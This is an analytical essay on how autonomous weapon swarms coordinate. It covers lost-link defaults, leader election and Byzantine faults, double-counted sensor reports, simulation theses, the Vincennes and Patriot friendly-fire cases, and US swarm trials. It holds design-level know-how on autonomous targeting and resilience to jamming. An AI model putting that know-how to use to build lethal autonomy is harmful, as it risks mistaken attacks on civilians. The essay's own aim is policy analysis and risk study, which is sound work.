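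Commanders also have reasons to prefer holding. Friendly troops may have entered the valley since the last message, the vehicle may turn out to be a decoy, or a ceasefire may have begun, which a single late strike could wreck. A drone that returns can fly again, and a commander can often order the missed attack again an hour later, but nobody can undo a mistaken attack. The case for holding is even stronger for civilians, because a lost link removes a person's last chance to correct a mistake or notice that a crew is surrendering.

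Suppose, as an invented example, that the link fails on 100 missions and that the commander would have recalled five of them. If the weapons attack when they hear nothing, they make five unwanted attacks, whereas if they hold, 95 wanted attacks don't happen. Attacking is the better default only if one unwanted attack is less bad than 19 missed ones. A commander might accept that for an isolated radar station that the operator has marked on a map. It is much harder to defend for a vehicle on a public road, where the harm is greater and recalls are likely to be more common. Holding by default also rewards the enemy for jamming, which makes failed links more frequent.

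The default can also change during a mission. An order to attack might expire at ten past twelve, after which silence means hold. Or the operator's station could send fresh permission every ten seconds, with each drone holding if it misses five in a row. To recall the drones, the operator stops sending. This recall can't get lost, because there is no message to lose, and it takes effect within about 50 seconds unless an enemy can forge the permissions. A shorter limit would stop the drones sooner but would also cancel more attacks by accident. With a limit of one missed message and the same 0.2 chance of loss, a drone would give up after the first lost message, on average within a minute of setting out. This rule still doesn't solve the generals' problem, because the last permission may reach C and not D, leaving ten seconds in which C may attack alone.

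## Which machine gives orders to the others, and what happens when it is lost?

When the operator's link fails, the machines may still be able to communicate with one another. One of them can then act as leader and divide the work within the limits that people set before launch. This helps only if the others all follow the same leader, and an enemy who can identify the leader will probably try to destroy it first. Whether a group needs a leader depends on how its designers arranged control.

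### Four models of control

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) sorts the possible arrangements into four models. Under central control, every machine reports to one planner, which gives each machine its task. Hierarchical control adds squad leaders between the planner and the rest. Under consensus, the machines vote or hold auctions like those between C, D and E. In emergent coordination, each machine reacts to its neighbours, or to changes others have made to the surroundings, as termites do when they build a mound.

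A hierarchy mainly reduces the planner's work. A planner that directs a hundred machines itself needs a hundred links. If ten squad leaders each direct nine other machines, the planner needs only ten links, and so does each squad leader, counting its link to the planner. Losing one squad leader cuts off nine machines, and losing the planner leaves ten squads that can still work separately.

The table follows Scharre's comparison. Scharre does not rate every model on every quality, so some entries are inferences from how the model works.

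| Model | Speed | Quality of plan | Predictability | Bandwidth needed | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Fast planning, slower reaction to local events | Potentially the best | High | High | Low, because everything depends on one planner |
| Hierarchical | Fast planning, with squad leaders reacting locally | Good | Fairly high | High, but spread over several leaders | Medium |
| Consensus | Slower, because agreement takes several rounds | Often good | Medium | Low | High |
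| Emergent | Immediate reaction, but slow to find a good plan | Variable | Low | None for direct messages | High, and immune to radio jamming |

A central planner can find a good plan quickly once it has the data, while ants need many trips to settle on the shortest route to food. But ants can react faster, because an ant that meets an obstacle turns at once, whereas a centrally controlled drone may have to report it and wait for a new order.

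Scharre uses the D-Day paratroopers to illustrate the strength of decentralised groups. The airdrop scattered them across Normandy and wrecked the Allied plan, but the Germans found the small groups very hard to counter. Scharre suggests that an order as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can convey a commander's intent. Such orders are risky to give to machines, because a machine following this one literally would also attack local farmers, who were not dressed like paratroopers either. A soldier would understand that the order did not include them.

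A swarm can also mix these models. Scharre proposes that a swarm use bandwidth when it is available and fall back on decentralised decisions when it is not. Different levels could use different models, with neighbouring machines coordinating emergently, a central program moving whole squads, and people setting the strategy. But changing models during a mission creates a new problem. If C is still set to follow a central planner after D has switched to an auction, C waits for an order while D proceeds without one.

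### Hierarchical and emergent swarms in 30,000 simulated missions

Scharre argues from general principles and reports no trial. In a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Employment of Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Drone Swarms to Enhance Ground Combat*, Gulosh (2018) tested two of the models in a simulated battle. Gulosh, a Marine Corps major, based the scenario on a mission from a deployment to Afghanistan. In the simulation, a Marine infantry company clears farmland and a village held by well-armed fighters. The battle lasts up to two and a half hours.

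The drones in the simulation are unarmed scouts. Cheap "seeker" drones detect people, and better-equipped "verification" drones work out whether those people are hostile. A human team then passes confirmed targets to mortars and artillery. The emergent swarm travels as one flock, while the hierarchical swarm divides into two smaller swarms, one for the farmland and one for the village. For comparison, Gulosh simulated the single Raven drone that such a company already had.

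| | Single drone | Emergent swarm | Hierarchical swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated missions | 6,500 | 12,900 | 12,900 |
| Average time to identify the first enemy | 15.5 minutes | 22.9 minutes | 30.6 minutes |
| Average Marine casualties | About 27.6 | 31.1 | 25.6 |

The figure of 28.5 casualties with a single drone in Gulosh's text needs correcting. It lies outside the confidence interval printed beside it, 27.5 to 27.7, and that interval fits the thesis's other figures better.

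The hierarchical swarm was the slowest to identify an enemy, but the Marines it supported suffered the fewest casualties. Gulosh attributes the low casualties to the swarm watching both routes, while the emergent swarm tended to gather over the farmland and miss fighters in the village before the Marines arrived. The evidence for this is mixed. Both swarms helped the mortars and artillery kill about twice as many fighters as the single drone did, but the two swarms differed by only about one fighter on average. Gulosh calls for more research into why Marine casualties differed so much more.

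The thesis's claim that a hierarchical swarm could cut casualties by up to 50 percent applies to the best combination of settings. On average, casualties were about 18 percent lower than with the emergent swarm and 7 percent lower than with the single drone. The 18 percent difference may be partly due to the hierarchical swarm having more drones. Gulosh set its number of drones per zone, so the same settings seem to have given it twice as many drones as the emergent swarm. Three verification drones with three seekers each would make 12 drones in the emergent swarm and 24 in the hierarchical one. However, Gulosh's recommended hierarchical swarm has 12 drones, fewer than the 15 in the recommended emergent swarm. The comparison with the single drone is even less reliable, because those missions also varied how fast the Marines walked and how well they shot.

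The simulation also contained little that resembles a chain of command. The drones in the two swarms had identical characteristics, and the software could not reassign a small swarm during the mission. Gulosh mostly tested the effect of dividing a search between two areas. The enemy could not shoot down any drones, so the simulation never tested the loss of a leader. It included civilians to make the search harder but did not count harm to them.

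In both swarms, the human team's speed in passing on targets affected casualties more than any other factor. With the emergent swarm, each extra 20 seconds of delay added about one Marine casualty. A faster hierarchy of machines may therefore achieve little if its reports have to wait for people to handle them, but those people are also the ones who could notice that a supposed fighter is a farmer.

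### Choosing and replacing a leader

The simplest way to replace a lost leader is to fix the order of succession before launch. Machine A leads, B takes over if A is lost, and C takes over if B is lost too. A sends a short signal every second to show that it is still working, and B takes over if several signals in a row fail to arrive.

The number of missed signals B waits for affects how often it takes over by mistake. If each signal has a 0.2 chance of being lost, independently of the others, B will miss three in a row after about two and a half minutes on average, even though nothing is wrong with A. If B waits for six missed signals, false alarms happen only about once every five and a half hours, but the group spends three more seconds without a leader when A really is lost. If a hill or a jammer blocks many signals in a row, B takes over while A is still leading.

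A fixed order of succession may also promote an unsuitable machine. B may be next in line but almost out of fuel, or behind a ridge where few of the others can receive its signals. In an election, the machines compare their current condition and choose a leader, for example the one with the best radio links. Elections take more messages and, like auctions, depend on accurate scores. They can still produce two leaders, because machines that have lost contact with each other can hold separate elections.

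A majority rule prevents the group from electing two leaders at once, if the machines follow it correctly. A machine may lead only if more than half of the original group votes for it, and no machine may vote for two candidates in the same election. With five machines, a leader needs three votes. Two leaders would need six votes between them, so at least one machine would have to vote twice.

The old leader, A, may keep giving orders because it hasn't received news of the election. One solution is to make its authority temporary. For example, A's authority might expire 10 seconds after a majority last confirmed it, and every machine that confirms A might not vote for anyone else for 12 seconds. As long as the machines' clocks run at nearly the same rate, A will stop giving orders before a rival can win. As in the coordinated attack problem, no rule can guarantee that every machine learns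 who won, and a machine that hasn't received the result has no leader to follow.

### When five machines split into three and two

Suppose a jammer splits the group while A is leading. A can reach only C, while B, D and E can still reach one another. In this split, called a partition, each part has a machine that can search and at least one that can strike.

Under a fixed succession, A goes on leading C, while B treats A as lost and takes charge of D and E. The group now has two leaders. A sends C to vehicle 1, and B, which has no information about that order, sends D there too. At best, this wastes a weapon. But if the operator can still reach A and cancels the attack, A calls off C while D flies on under B's orders.

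Under the majority rule, B can win three votes and lead D and E. A and C have only two votes, so A's authority expires and neither may lead. If the enemy then shoots down E, B and D also have only two votes. Four of the five machines still work, but neither group has a majority of the original five, so no machine may lead until the groups regain contact.

The group can avoid some of these deadlocks by changing its membership in time. While B, D and E still have a majority, they can agree to remove A and C from the list. The group then has three members, so if E is then lost, B and D are still a majority. The change is safe only because a majority of the old group made it. If any part of the group could remove members by itself, A and C could also declare themselves a complete group of two, and there would again be two leaders.

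Heavy losses are a more basic problem. If each of five machines has an independent 80 percent chance of surviving, at least three survive about 94 percent of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, at least one survives about 97 percent of the time, but three or more survive only half the time. If a majority of the original five must choose the leader, the group would therefore have no leader in half of such missions. Database designers accept such stoppages because they can repair the failed computers, which is rarely possible over a battlefield.

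A commander may still prefer that the group stop rather than have two leaders. A part of the group with no leader can avoid collisions, keep watching and fly home. The commander must also decide whether it may finish an attack that a person has already approved, as with a single drone that loses contact.

The part with the majority of machines may also be out of the operator's reach. In the example, the majority rule gives the lead to B, although the operator can speak only to A and C. The designers could instead require the operator to confirm any new leader that directs attacks. Only the part in contact with the operator could then attack under a new leader, however few machines it had. But an enemy could prevent both parts from doing so by jamming the operator's link.

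### A member that sends false reports

Majority rule protects a group against machines that go silent, but not against a machine that sends false messages because it is faulty or an enemy has taken it over. If D can reach both parts and votes in both elections, A gets votes from A, C and D, while B gets votes from B, D and E, so both have a majority.

Computer scientists call the task of agreeing on a leader's order when some machines may send false reports the Byzantine generals problem. All the machines that work correctly must end up with the same order, and if the leader works correctly, that must be the order it gave. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that, when messages carry no signatures, a group needs at least four members to tolerate one that sends false reports.

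Three machines are too few. Suppose A leads, B hears "attack" from A, and C reports that A's order was "hold". B cannot tell which of two things has happened:

- C is faulty and has misreported A's order. A is sound, so B must attack.
- A is faulty and has sent B and C different orders. B and C are both sound, so they must do the same thing.

Since both cases look identical to B, it has to attack in both. In the second case, C received "hold" from A and a report of "attack" from B, which is exactly what it would receive if A were sound and B faulty, so C must hold. B therefore attacks while C holds, although both are sound. More messages between the three do not help, because a faulty machine can keep its false messages consistent.

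With a fourth machine, the working machines can agree even if one is faulty. The leader, A, sends its order to B, C and D, each of which tells the other two what it received and then follows the majority. If A orders an attack and C misreports it, B receives "attack" from A and D but "hold" from C, so it attacks, and so does D. If A is faulty and sends "attack" to B and C but "hold" to D, each of the three ends up with two "attacks" and one "hold", so they all attack.

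In general, tolerating *f* members that send false reports takes at least 3*f* + 1 members. Five machines can tolerate one such member, the same number as four machines can, and tolerating two takes seven. If the group of five loses two machines, the remaining three cannot tolerate any.

Three machines are enough for this task if they sign their orders digitally. As long as the others can check A's signature but not forge it, C cannot alter A's order when passing it on. If A signs both "attack" and "hold", B and C exchange the two orders, detect the contradiction and fall back on a default such as holding. But both the signed and unsigned methods assume that messages between working machines arrive, which jamming can prevent. They also establish only that the machines agree. A's signature will be valid even on a report that misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher.

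### Hierarchies that rebuild themselves

Recent robotics research tries to combine a leader's overview with the resilience of a leaderless group. In the doctoral thesis *Resilient coordination in aerial robot swarms*, Oğuz (2025) accepts the usual objections to a single controller but argues that fully decentralised behaviour becomes harder to design and manage as swarms grow larger and faster. Small errors also matter more in the air, where a misjudged path can cause a collision.

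Oğuz and colleagues developed the "self-organizing nervous system", in which robots form temporary networks. In each network, a leader combines the information from its part of the swarm and coordinates the other robots. The networks can split and merge, and another robot can replace any leader during the mission. Robots can use a related set of procedures to rebuild their formation after networks split or merge or a robot leaves, so that each robot still has enough neighbours to measure its position.

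Unlike majority rule, this system lets each part of a divided network continue under its own leader, however small that part is. That makes sense for keeping formation or searching an area, since two groups can fly well under two leaders. But it would not by itself prevent two leaders from sending weapons at the same vehicle, or one from continuing an attack that the other had cancelled. An armed group might need both approaches, with easily replaced leaders for flying and a stricter rule for attacking.

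Oğuz also addresses faults that come and go, such as delays, noise and brief losses of signal. Each may be harmless alone, but together they can gradually spoil the swarm's coordination. The robots therefore prepare backup routes to their leaders in advance. A statistical test compares how likely the received information would be from a sound source and from a faulty one. If it would be 20 times as likely from a faulty source, for example, that is strong evidence of a fault. The robots can then switch to a backup route, which Oğuz demonstrated in a swarm of 200 robots. The method is aimed at intermittent faults. A robot controlled by an enemy is a harder problem, because the enemy can try to make its false reports look normal.

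### The Soviet missile with a leader

The best-known claim of a hierarchy among weapons concerns the P-700 Granit, a Soviet anti-ship missile that entered service in 1983. *Watch Russia's Only Operational Battlecruiser Launch A Massive "Shipwreck" Anti-Ship Missile* (Rogoway, 2017) describes a group of missiles flying towards an enemy fleet. One climbs, finds the ships with its own sensors, classifies them and assigns them as targets to the missiles below. If the defenders shoot it down, another takes its place. If the claim is true, the Granit used central control with automatic succession.

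Having only one missile climb makes physical sense, because it can see farther while the others stay low and hidden. Because the Earth is curved, a missile flying 25 metres above the sea can detect the top of a 25-metre mast from only about 40 kilometres away, while one at 2,500 metres can do so from about 225. If a second missile took over by mistake while the leader was still flying, it would do the attacker little harm. Both would climb and perhaps pick the same ship, whereas a group with no leader might miss the fleet altogether. Majority rule would suit these missiles poorly because they cannot wait or return.

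There is little evidence that Granit works this way. Rogoway gives no source for the description, and the article accompanied footage of a single missile's test launch, which could not show how a group operates. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, repeats the description of a leader and a successor, with groups of four to eight missiles. Citizendium's *P-700 3M-45 Granat* reports "substantial speculation" about how the missiles find their way to the target area, and says only that they "may" use a leader.

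Accounts also disagree about what the high missile does. According to CMANO-DB, a database of weapons for a naval war game, it sends its radar data back to the launching ship or submarine, which then designates the targets. Citizendium mentions this as a possibility too. In this version the decision returns to a crewed vessel, whereas in Rogoway's a machine allocates the targets. Several of these accounts use very similar phrases, so they probably repeat one another and should not count as independent confirmation.

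Earlier Soviet missiles are better documented. Efremov, a former chief designer at the bureau that developed them, describes them in *Cruise Missiles*. On the P-6, an operator watched a radar picture of the enemy ships, chose one and ordered the missile to dive, after which it steered itself. The P-6 could also select a target on its own in another mode. Its successor, the Bazalt, kept the remote control. A leading Granit missile would thus have taken over a job that a person had been doing. This would have been a plausible next step for the designers, but the earlier missiles do not prove that the Granit worked this way.

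### China's robot wolves

China's armed four-legged robots have attracted similar claims. A state-owned arms company displayed its "robot wolves" at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, and state media have since shown such machines exercising with infantry. The publicity describes packs in which some robots scout, others carry weapons and others carry supplies.

Robots A and B search while C, D and E strike, but this division of roles alone does not give any of them authority to assign tasks to the rest. A robot wolf that scouts ahead and sends pictures to the others may look like the leader of the pack when it is only supplying images. Soldiers could also be steering each robot separately, and the film would look much the same. A convincing test would remove the robot that assigns the tasks, without warning and with the soldiers' controls switched off, and record whether another robot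 took over its work.

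## Does sharing information prevent mistaken attacks or spread them?

Machines that agree on a leader, a target and a time can still attack a bus by mistake. Whether shared reports make such a mistake less likely depends largely on where the reports come from.

Suppose the valley contains 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. A and B each run recognition software that reports 90 percent of the real targets but also 10 percent of the harmless objects. A therefore reports 90 real targets and 90 harmless objects, so only 50 percent of the objects it reports are real targets. If B then looks at those 180 objects, and its errors are independent of A's, it confirms 81 real targets and 9 harmless objects. Of the objects that both report, 90 percent are real targets.

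Now suppose B never looks and only relays A's report. C receives two messages, but the chance that the object is a real target is still 50 percent. If C treats the messages as independent, it calculates the chance as 90 percent, and a third copy would raise the figure to almost 99 percent. Under a rule that allows an attack at 90 percent, half of C's attacks would hit something harmless.

### One report counted twice

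Double counting is hard to spot because machines rarely forward a report unchanged. Machine B may merge machine A's report with its own track and send the result to machine C, which merges that result with the copy of A's report it received directly. If C then sends its conclusion to A, A may treat its own report as new evidence. The whole group's confidence can rise to near certainty even though only one machine has observed the target.

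One safeguard is to label every report with its sensor and measurement time, so that receivers can discard repeats. This works well if machines pass on their original measurements, but that takes bandwidth. If a machine sends only an estimate merged from several reports, the receiver can't easily remove a report it has already counted.

Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, does not require C to know where the estimates came from. The usual method combines two position estimates with typical errors *a* and *b* into one with error *s*, where 1/*s*² = 1/*a*² + 1/*b*². Combining two copies of a report with a 10-metre error therefore appears to reduce the error to 7 metres. Covariance intersection instead uses 1/*s*² = *w*/*a*² + (1 − *w*)/*b*², where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Two copies of the 10-metre report still give an error of 10 metres,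 whatever the weight.

Covariance intersection can still benefit from reports that complement each other. Suppose A's error is 10 metres along a road and 50 metres across it, while B's is the reverse. With equal weights, the combined error is about 14 metres in both directions. The usual method would give just under 10 metres, but that figure is right only if the reports are independent. Covariance intersection gives up some precision to avoid overstating its accuracy. It also assumes that A and B have stated their errors accurately.

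C could treat reports about an object's identity in the same way, by averaging the strengths of the two reports instead of multiplying them. Its estimate would then stay at 50 percent after a relayed report. But it would also stay at 50 percent if B had really looked at the object, so averaging discards genuine confirmation too.

### Two machines with the same blind spot

Labels cannot show every kind of dependence. Even if B takes its own picture of the vehicle, whatever fooled A may also fool B if both run the same recognition model.

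Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates the effect for an area with three types of harmless object. The first type makes up 60 percent of the objects and causes a false report 5 percent of the time. The second makes up 10 percent and causes one 10 percent of the time, and the third makes up 30 percent and causes one 20 percent of the time. The average chance of a false report is 10 percent. Once one weapon has made a false report, however, the object probably belongs to the third type, and the chance that another weapon makes the same mistake about it rises to 14.5 percent.

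In the valley, this would reduce the value of B's confirmation only slightly, from 90 percent to about 86. But the figure depends on how similar the machines' errors are. If B always gives the same report as A, right or wrong, its agreement adds nothing and the figure falls back to 50 percent. Jacques recommends search paths that are offset from one another or approach from different directions, so that weapons don't all see an object from the same angle. Using different kinds of sensor should also help, since an object that looks like a target on camera may not look like one on radar.

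A target identification needs an independent check even when its confidence score is high. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes image-recognition networks that classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Another copy of the same network would be just as confident about the same picture. More broadly, Scharre warns that a software flaw in one weapon probably exists in every identical weapon, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once.

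### Joint attack in simulation

Two master's theses from the US Air Force Institute of Technology tested how sharing information affects a group of small, single-use weapons that search for their own targets. Jacques supervised both, so their findings are not fully independent either.

In *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search* (Gillen, 2001), eight weapons search about 300 square kilometres for 20 minutes. The area contains eight real targets, two similar-looking non-targets and scattered clutter. A weapon that identifies a target attacks it and broadcasts the target's position. The others then decide whether to join the attack or keep searching, based on their remaining fuel, the target's priority, whether they are flying towards it and how many weapons have already gone to attack it. Gillen adjusted the weight of these factors for each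 scenario and ran each setting 200 times.

The main scenarios had a low false-alarm rate, about one mistaken attack per 190 square kilometres searched. A weak warhead destroyed what it hit 50 percent of the time, and a strong one 80 percent.

| Scenario | Different targets destroyed, no sharing | Different targets destroyed, joint attack | Hits on real targets, no sharing | Hits on real targets, joint attack |
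|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak warhead, clustered targets | 2.70 | 2.81 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Strong warhead, clustered targets | 4.13 | 4.18 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| Weak warhead, scattered targets | 2.72 | 2.70 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Strong warhead, scattered targets | 3.93 | 3.99 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Gillen reports overall improvements of 5 to 7 percent, but these are averages of four measures, three of which improve when the same target is hit again. The number of different targets destroyed rose by 4 percent at most and fell slightly in one scenario. When Gillen used the best settings for one scenario in another, the gain was usually 2 percent or less, and sometimes the group did worse than without sharing.

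Joint attack could not make up for a higher rate of false alarms. When one weapon mistook clutter for a target, it sent the clutter's position to the others, and some of them abandoned their search to fly there. They might recognise the mistake on arrival, but this became less likely as the recognition software got worse. In Gillen's graphs, sharing did little extra harm at high false-alarm rates, mainly because the tuned weapons waited until late in their flights before joining an attack. By then, many had already destroyed themselves attacking clutter. Settings that encouraged them to join earlier made the results worse.

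Sharing did help with missed targets. If one weapon flew past a real target without recognising it, another might identify the target later and call the first one back. Gillen therefore suggests tuning recognition software to avoid false alarms, even if it misses more real targets, and relying on cooperation to recover some of those missed targets.

### Joint classification in simulation

The following year, *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) distinguished two uses of shared information. A group of eight weapons followed one of three rules. With no cooperation, each weapon attacked only targets it had identified itself. Under joint attack, any weapon could attack a target that another had identified. Under joint classification, the group needed more than one look at an object, from the same weapon or several, before any weapon could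 attack it.

The table gives averages per mission for a warhead with a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. The false-alarm rate is the average number of mistaken attacks that a single look would cause per 100 square kilometres searched.

| False-alarm rate | Targets destroyed: no cooperation | Joint attack | Joint classification | Mistaken attacks: no cooperation | Joint attack | Joint classification |
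|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 1.28 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.65 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.78 | 3.72 | 0 | 0.41 |

When there were no false alarms, joint classification destroyed fewer targets than no cooperation because the weapons spent time on second looks instead of searching. As false alarms became common, it did better by comparison because it wasted fewer weapons. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5, it destroyed only 0.03 fewer targets per mission than no cooperation and avoided more than one mistaken attack. A commander who considers hitting a bus much worse than missing a launcher would prefer joint classification even at false-alarm rates well below the point where it destroys more targets.

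At every rate, joint attack destroyed fewer targets than no cooperation because too many weapons gathered on the same few objects. Dunkel's tuning procedure weighed destroyed targets against mistaken attacks, and at the rate in the last row it chose settings that stopped the weapons from attacking anything. The zeros in that row therefore do not show that joint attack had become safe.

At the two middle rates, joint attack also led to fewer mistaken attacks than no cooperation. This counts against the prediction that sharing an error always leads to more mistaken attacks. But Dunkel tuned each rule separately, so the difference may be due to more cautious settings under joint attack.

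These figures come from a second round of experiments. In the first, cooperation generally did not increase the number of targets destroyed, and Dunkel traced this partly to a scoring formula that rewarded hits even on targets already destroyed. Dunkel then changed the formula and some of the weapons' calculations and repeated a limited number of scenarios. Dunkel had good reasons for the changes, but someone should repeat the test on new scenarios before relying on the exact numbers.

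The simulation's assumptions also favoured joint classification. Communications were perfect, targets never moved, and the result of each look was drawn at random, independently of other looks and of the viewing angle. A harmless object was mistaken for a target in 20 percent of single looks, so two independent looks would both be wrong only 4 percent of the time. If both looks were prone to the same mistake, the improvement would be smaller.

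A simpler test by Jacques shows the same trade-off. Two weapons follow the same path in search of one target, and each recognises it 80 percent of the time. If both must recognise it before they attack, the chance of recognition falls to 64 percent. With a strong warhead and few false alarms, this requirement lowered the mission success rate from 72 to 70 percent, but with ten times as many false alarms, it raised the rate from 20 to 49 percent. This test also treated the weapons' errors as independent.

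### The track number in the Vincennes shootdown

Networks with people in them can fail even when the data are correct. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards the ship.

The cruiser was exchanging tracks with a nearby frigate, USS Sides. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, knew the airliner as track 4474. The ship's Aegis combat system had matched the airliner to the track from Sides, number 4131, and reassigned the number 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

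The computer had removed a duplicate, which the ships in the Johns Hopkins missile simulation often failed to do. But Rogers was still using the old number, so he got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. When a label in a shared record changes, both the people and the machines using it need the new one.

The network also failed to carry a correct judgement. David Carlson, captain of the Sides, saw the aircraft climbing steadily, detected no radar emissions typical of an F-14, and concluded that it was a civilian airliner. The U.S. Naval Institute's *vincennes case study* also reports that Carlson thought track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft. He did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the Vincennes had better data.

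Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry into the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the inquiry blamed both Iran's actions and errors by the Navy. The inquiry found that the team watching the aircraft had misread its speed, bearing and transponder signals while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. In an endorsement included in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the shootdown a regrettable accident with several contributing factors.

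The swapped track numbers may explain one of the crew's errors, but the swap has not been established as the cause of the whole disaster. *The Vicennes incident*, a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, used Fogarty's unclassified data to examine whether the swap could explain the crew's confusion over whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The swap would not obviously explain why the crew misread the transponder signals.

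### The Patriot losses in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre draws on the later investigations to explain both incidents.

On March 24, a battery's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the Tornado as friendly failed. An operator had to approve the shot, but accepted the computer's classification. The battery's missile killed the crew. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. An Army investigation criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

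The British Ministry of Defence's own inquiry found that too little information sharing had also contributed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which might have given the operator a reason to doubt the classification. Without it, the operator's approval added no new evidence, as when B relays A's report.

On April 2, another battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the system to "ready" to prepare for an attack, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why it hit the jet, though it may have locked on after finding no missile. A check by a separate radar not subject to the same interference might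 have helped this crew, but more messages about the false track would not have.

The Patriots' record also shows why a low error rate can be misleading. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties among 60 batteries, so the batteries had perhaps millions of chances to hit a friendly aircraft. They did so in only two engagements, but those were 18 percent of the 11 engagements they made. A test with a few hundred flights could easily have missed the problem.

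### Errors that grow through interaction

A false track is most dangerous when machines' reactions to it produce new evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose D attacks a harmless vehicle and C's software classifies the explosion as enemy fire. C then attacks the same area, and E detects two explosions. C and E have detected real explosions, but both explosions resulted from D's mistake.

Two opposing groups can escalate each other's responses in the same way. Suppose each side sends three drones for every two it detects, and each response takes ten seconds. A false track of four drones leads one side to send six. The other side answers with nine, and after a minute the latest response is about 45 drones. If each side sent only one drone for every two it detected, the exchange would die out. The result depends on both sides' rules, and engineers can test how their own machines respond but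 are unlikely to know the enemy's rule.

Scharre compares this danger to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 percent within minutes. The first official report blamed the reactions of high-speed trading programs and an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours. Other researchers dispute that account, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The case therefore illustrates how quickly programs can react to each other better than it illustrates how such a spiral starts. An enemy might also start a spiral on purpose by sending signals it expects the machines to respond to.

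Scharre argues that in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another, serious accidents are rare but inevitable over a long enough time. The harm depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. A faulty missile can hit one wrong target, while a faulty drone carrying many missiles can keep firing until it has none left. The Patriot crews did not prevent the first mistakes, but they could halt the system afterwards.

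One objection to this argument is that nobody can reliably predict how often such accidents will happen. Scharre accepts this, and also that aviation and nuclear power have become much safer with experience. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, the risk of a rare large failure might still be worth taking. However, airlines learn from millions of routine flights that nobody is trying to crash, and armies cannot rehearse against an enemy's secret software in the same way.

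The Army's criticism of Patriot culture also casts doubt on the claim that people make varied mistakes, because it suggests that crews with the same training and displays can share a blind spot. A person is most useful as a check when they have information that the machines lack. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm because he thought a real first strike would hardly consist of only five. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov's expectation about how a war would begin did not come from the satellites, so their error had not affected it.

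Scharre proposes combining automatic and human checks. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, automatically marks zones around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person then confirms each target. Using both checks protects against more kinds of failure than using either alone, but only if the person has time to look and does not simply accept the computer's result.

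Stock exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. No outside authority can pause a war, but each side could limit its own machines, for example by allowing a group only three attacks before an operator must renew its permission. Such a limit would stop a spiral even if nobody understood its cause. It would also stop the group during a real mass attack, and an enemy who learned of the limit could use it up with decoys.

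## What have coordinated weapons done in tests and in war?

The theses on search weapons assumed perfect radio links and targets that never moved. Real systems have to work without either, and armies and companies have now tried enough of these systems to allow some comparison. However, nearly every account comes from a manufacturer, the armed force that paid for the system, or an enemy who recovered the wreckage.

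### American trials from 2016 to 2021

On October 25, 2016, three American fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake in California. The Department of Defense announced that the drones had made collective decisions, adapted their formation and closed up after losses. William Roper, whose office sponsored the test, said every Perdix communicated with every other, so the swarm had no leader and could adjust as drones joined or left. Connecting each pair separately would have required 5,253 links, so the drones presumably broadcast their messages or relayed them.

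The announcement describes no attack. Perdix therefore supports the boids simulation's lesson that a group can fly together without a leader, but it is no evidence of how a group should choose which drone attacks. NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake*, an account from the US Navy's aviation command, records that a CBS television crew filmed the exercise, so outsiders saw the swarm fly, but film cannot show how the drones made decisions.

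DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, then tested whether aircraft could divide an attack among themselves when jamming cut them off, in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE). DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander gave the group its objectives. The aircraft shared information, divided the tasks and searched for targets behind a simulated air-defence network. When communications failed, they continued without live human direction.

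Some of those targets appeared only during the mission. If an aircraft loses contact and then attacks such a target, a person selected that target only if they had approved, in advance, a specific group that includes it. DARPA did not explain how the commander had specified these targets, so an armed CODE aircraft might count as an autonomous weapon.

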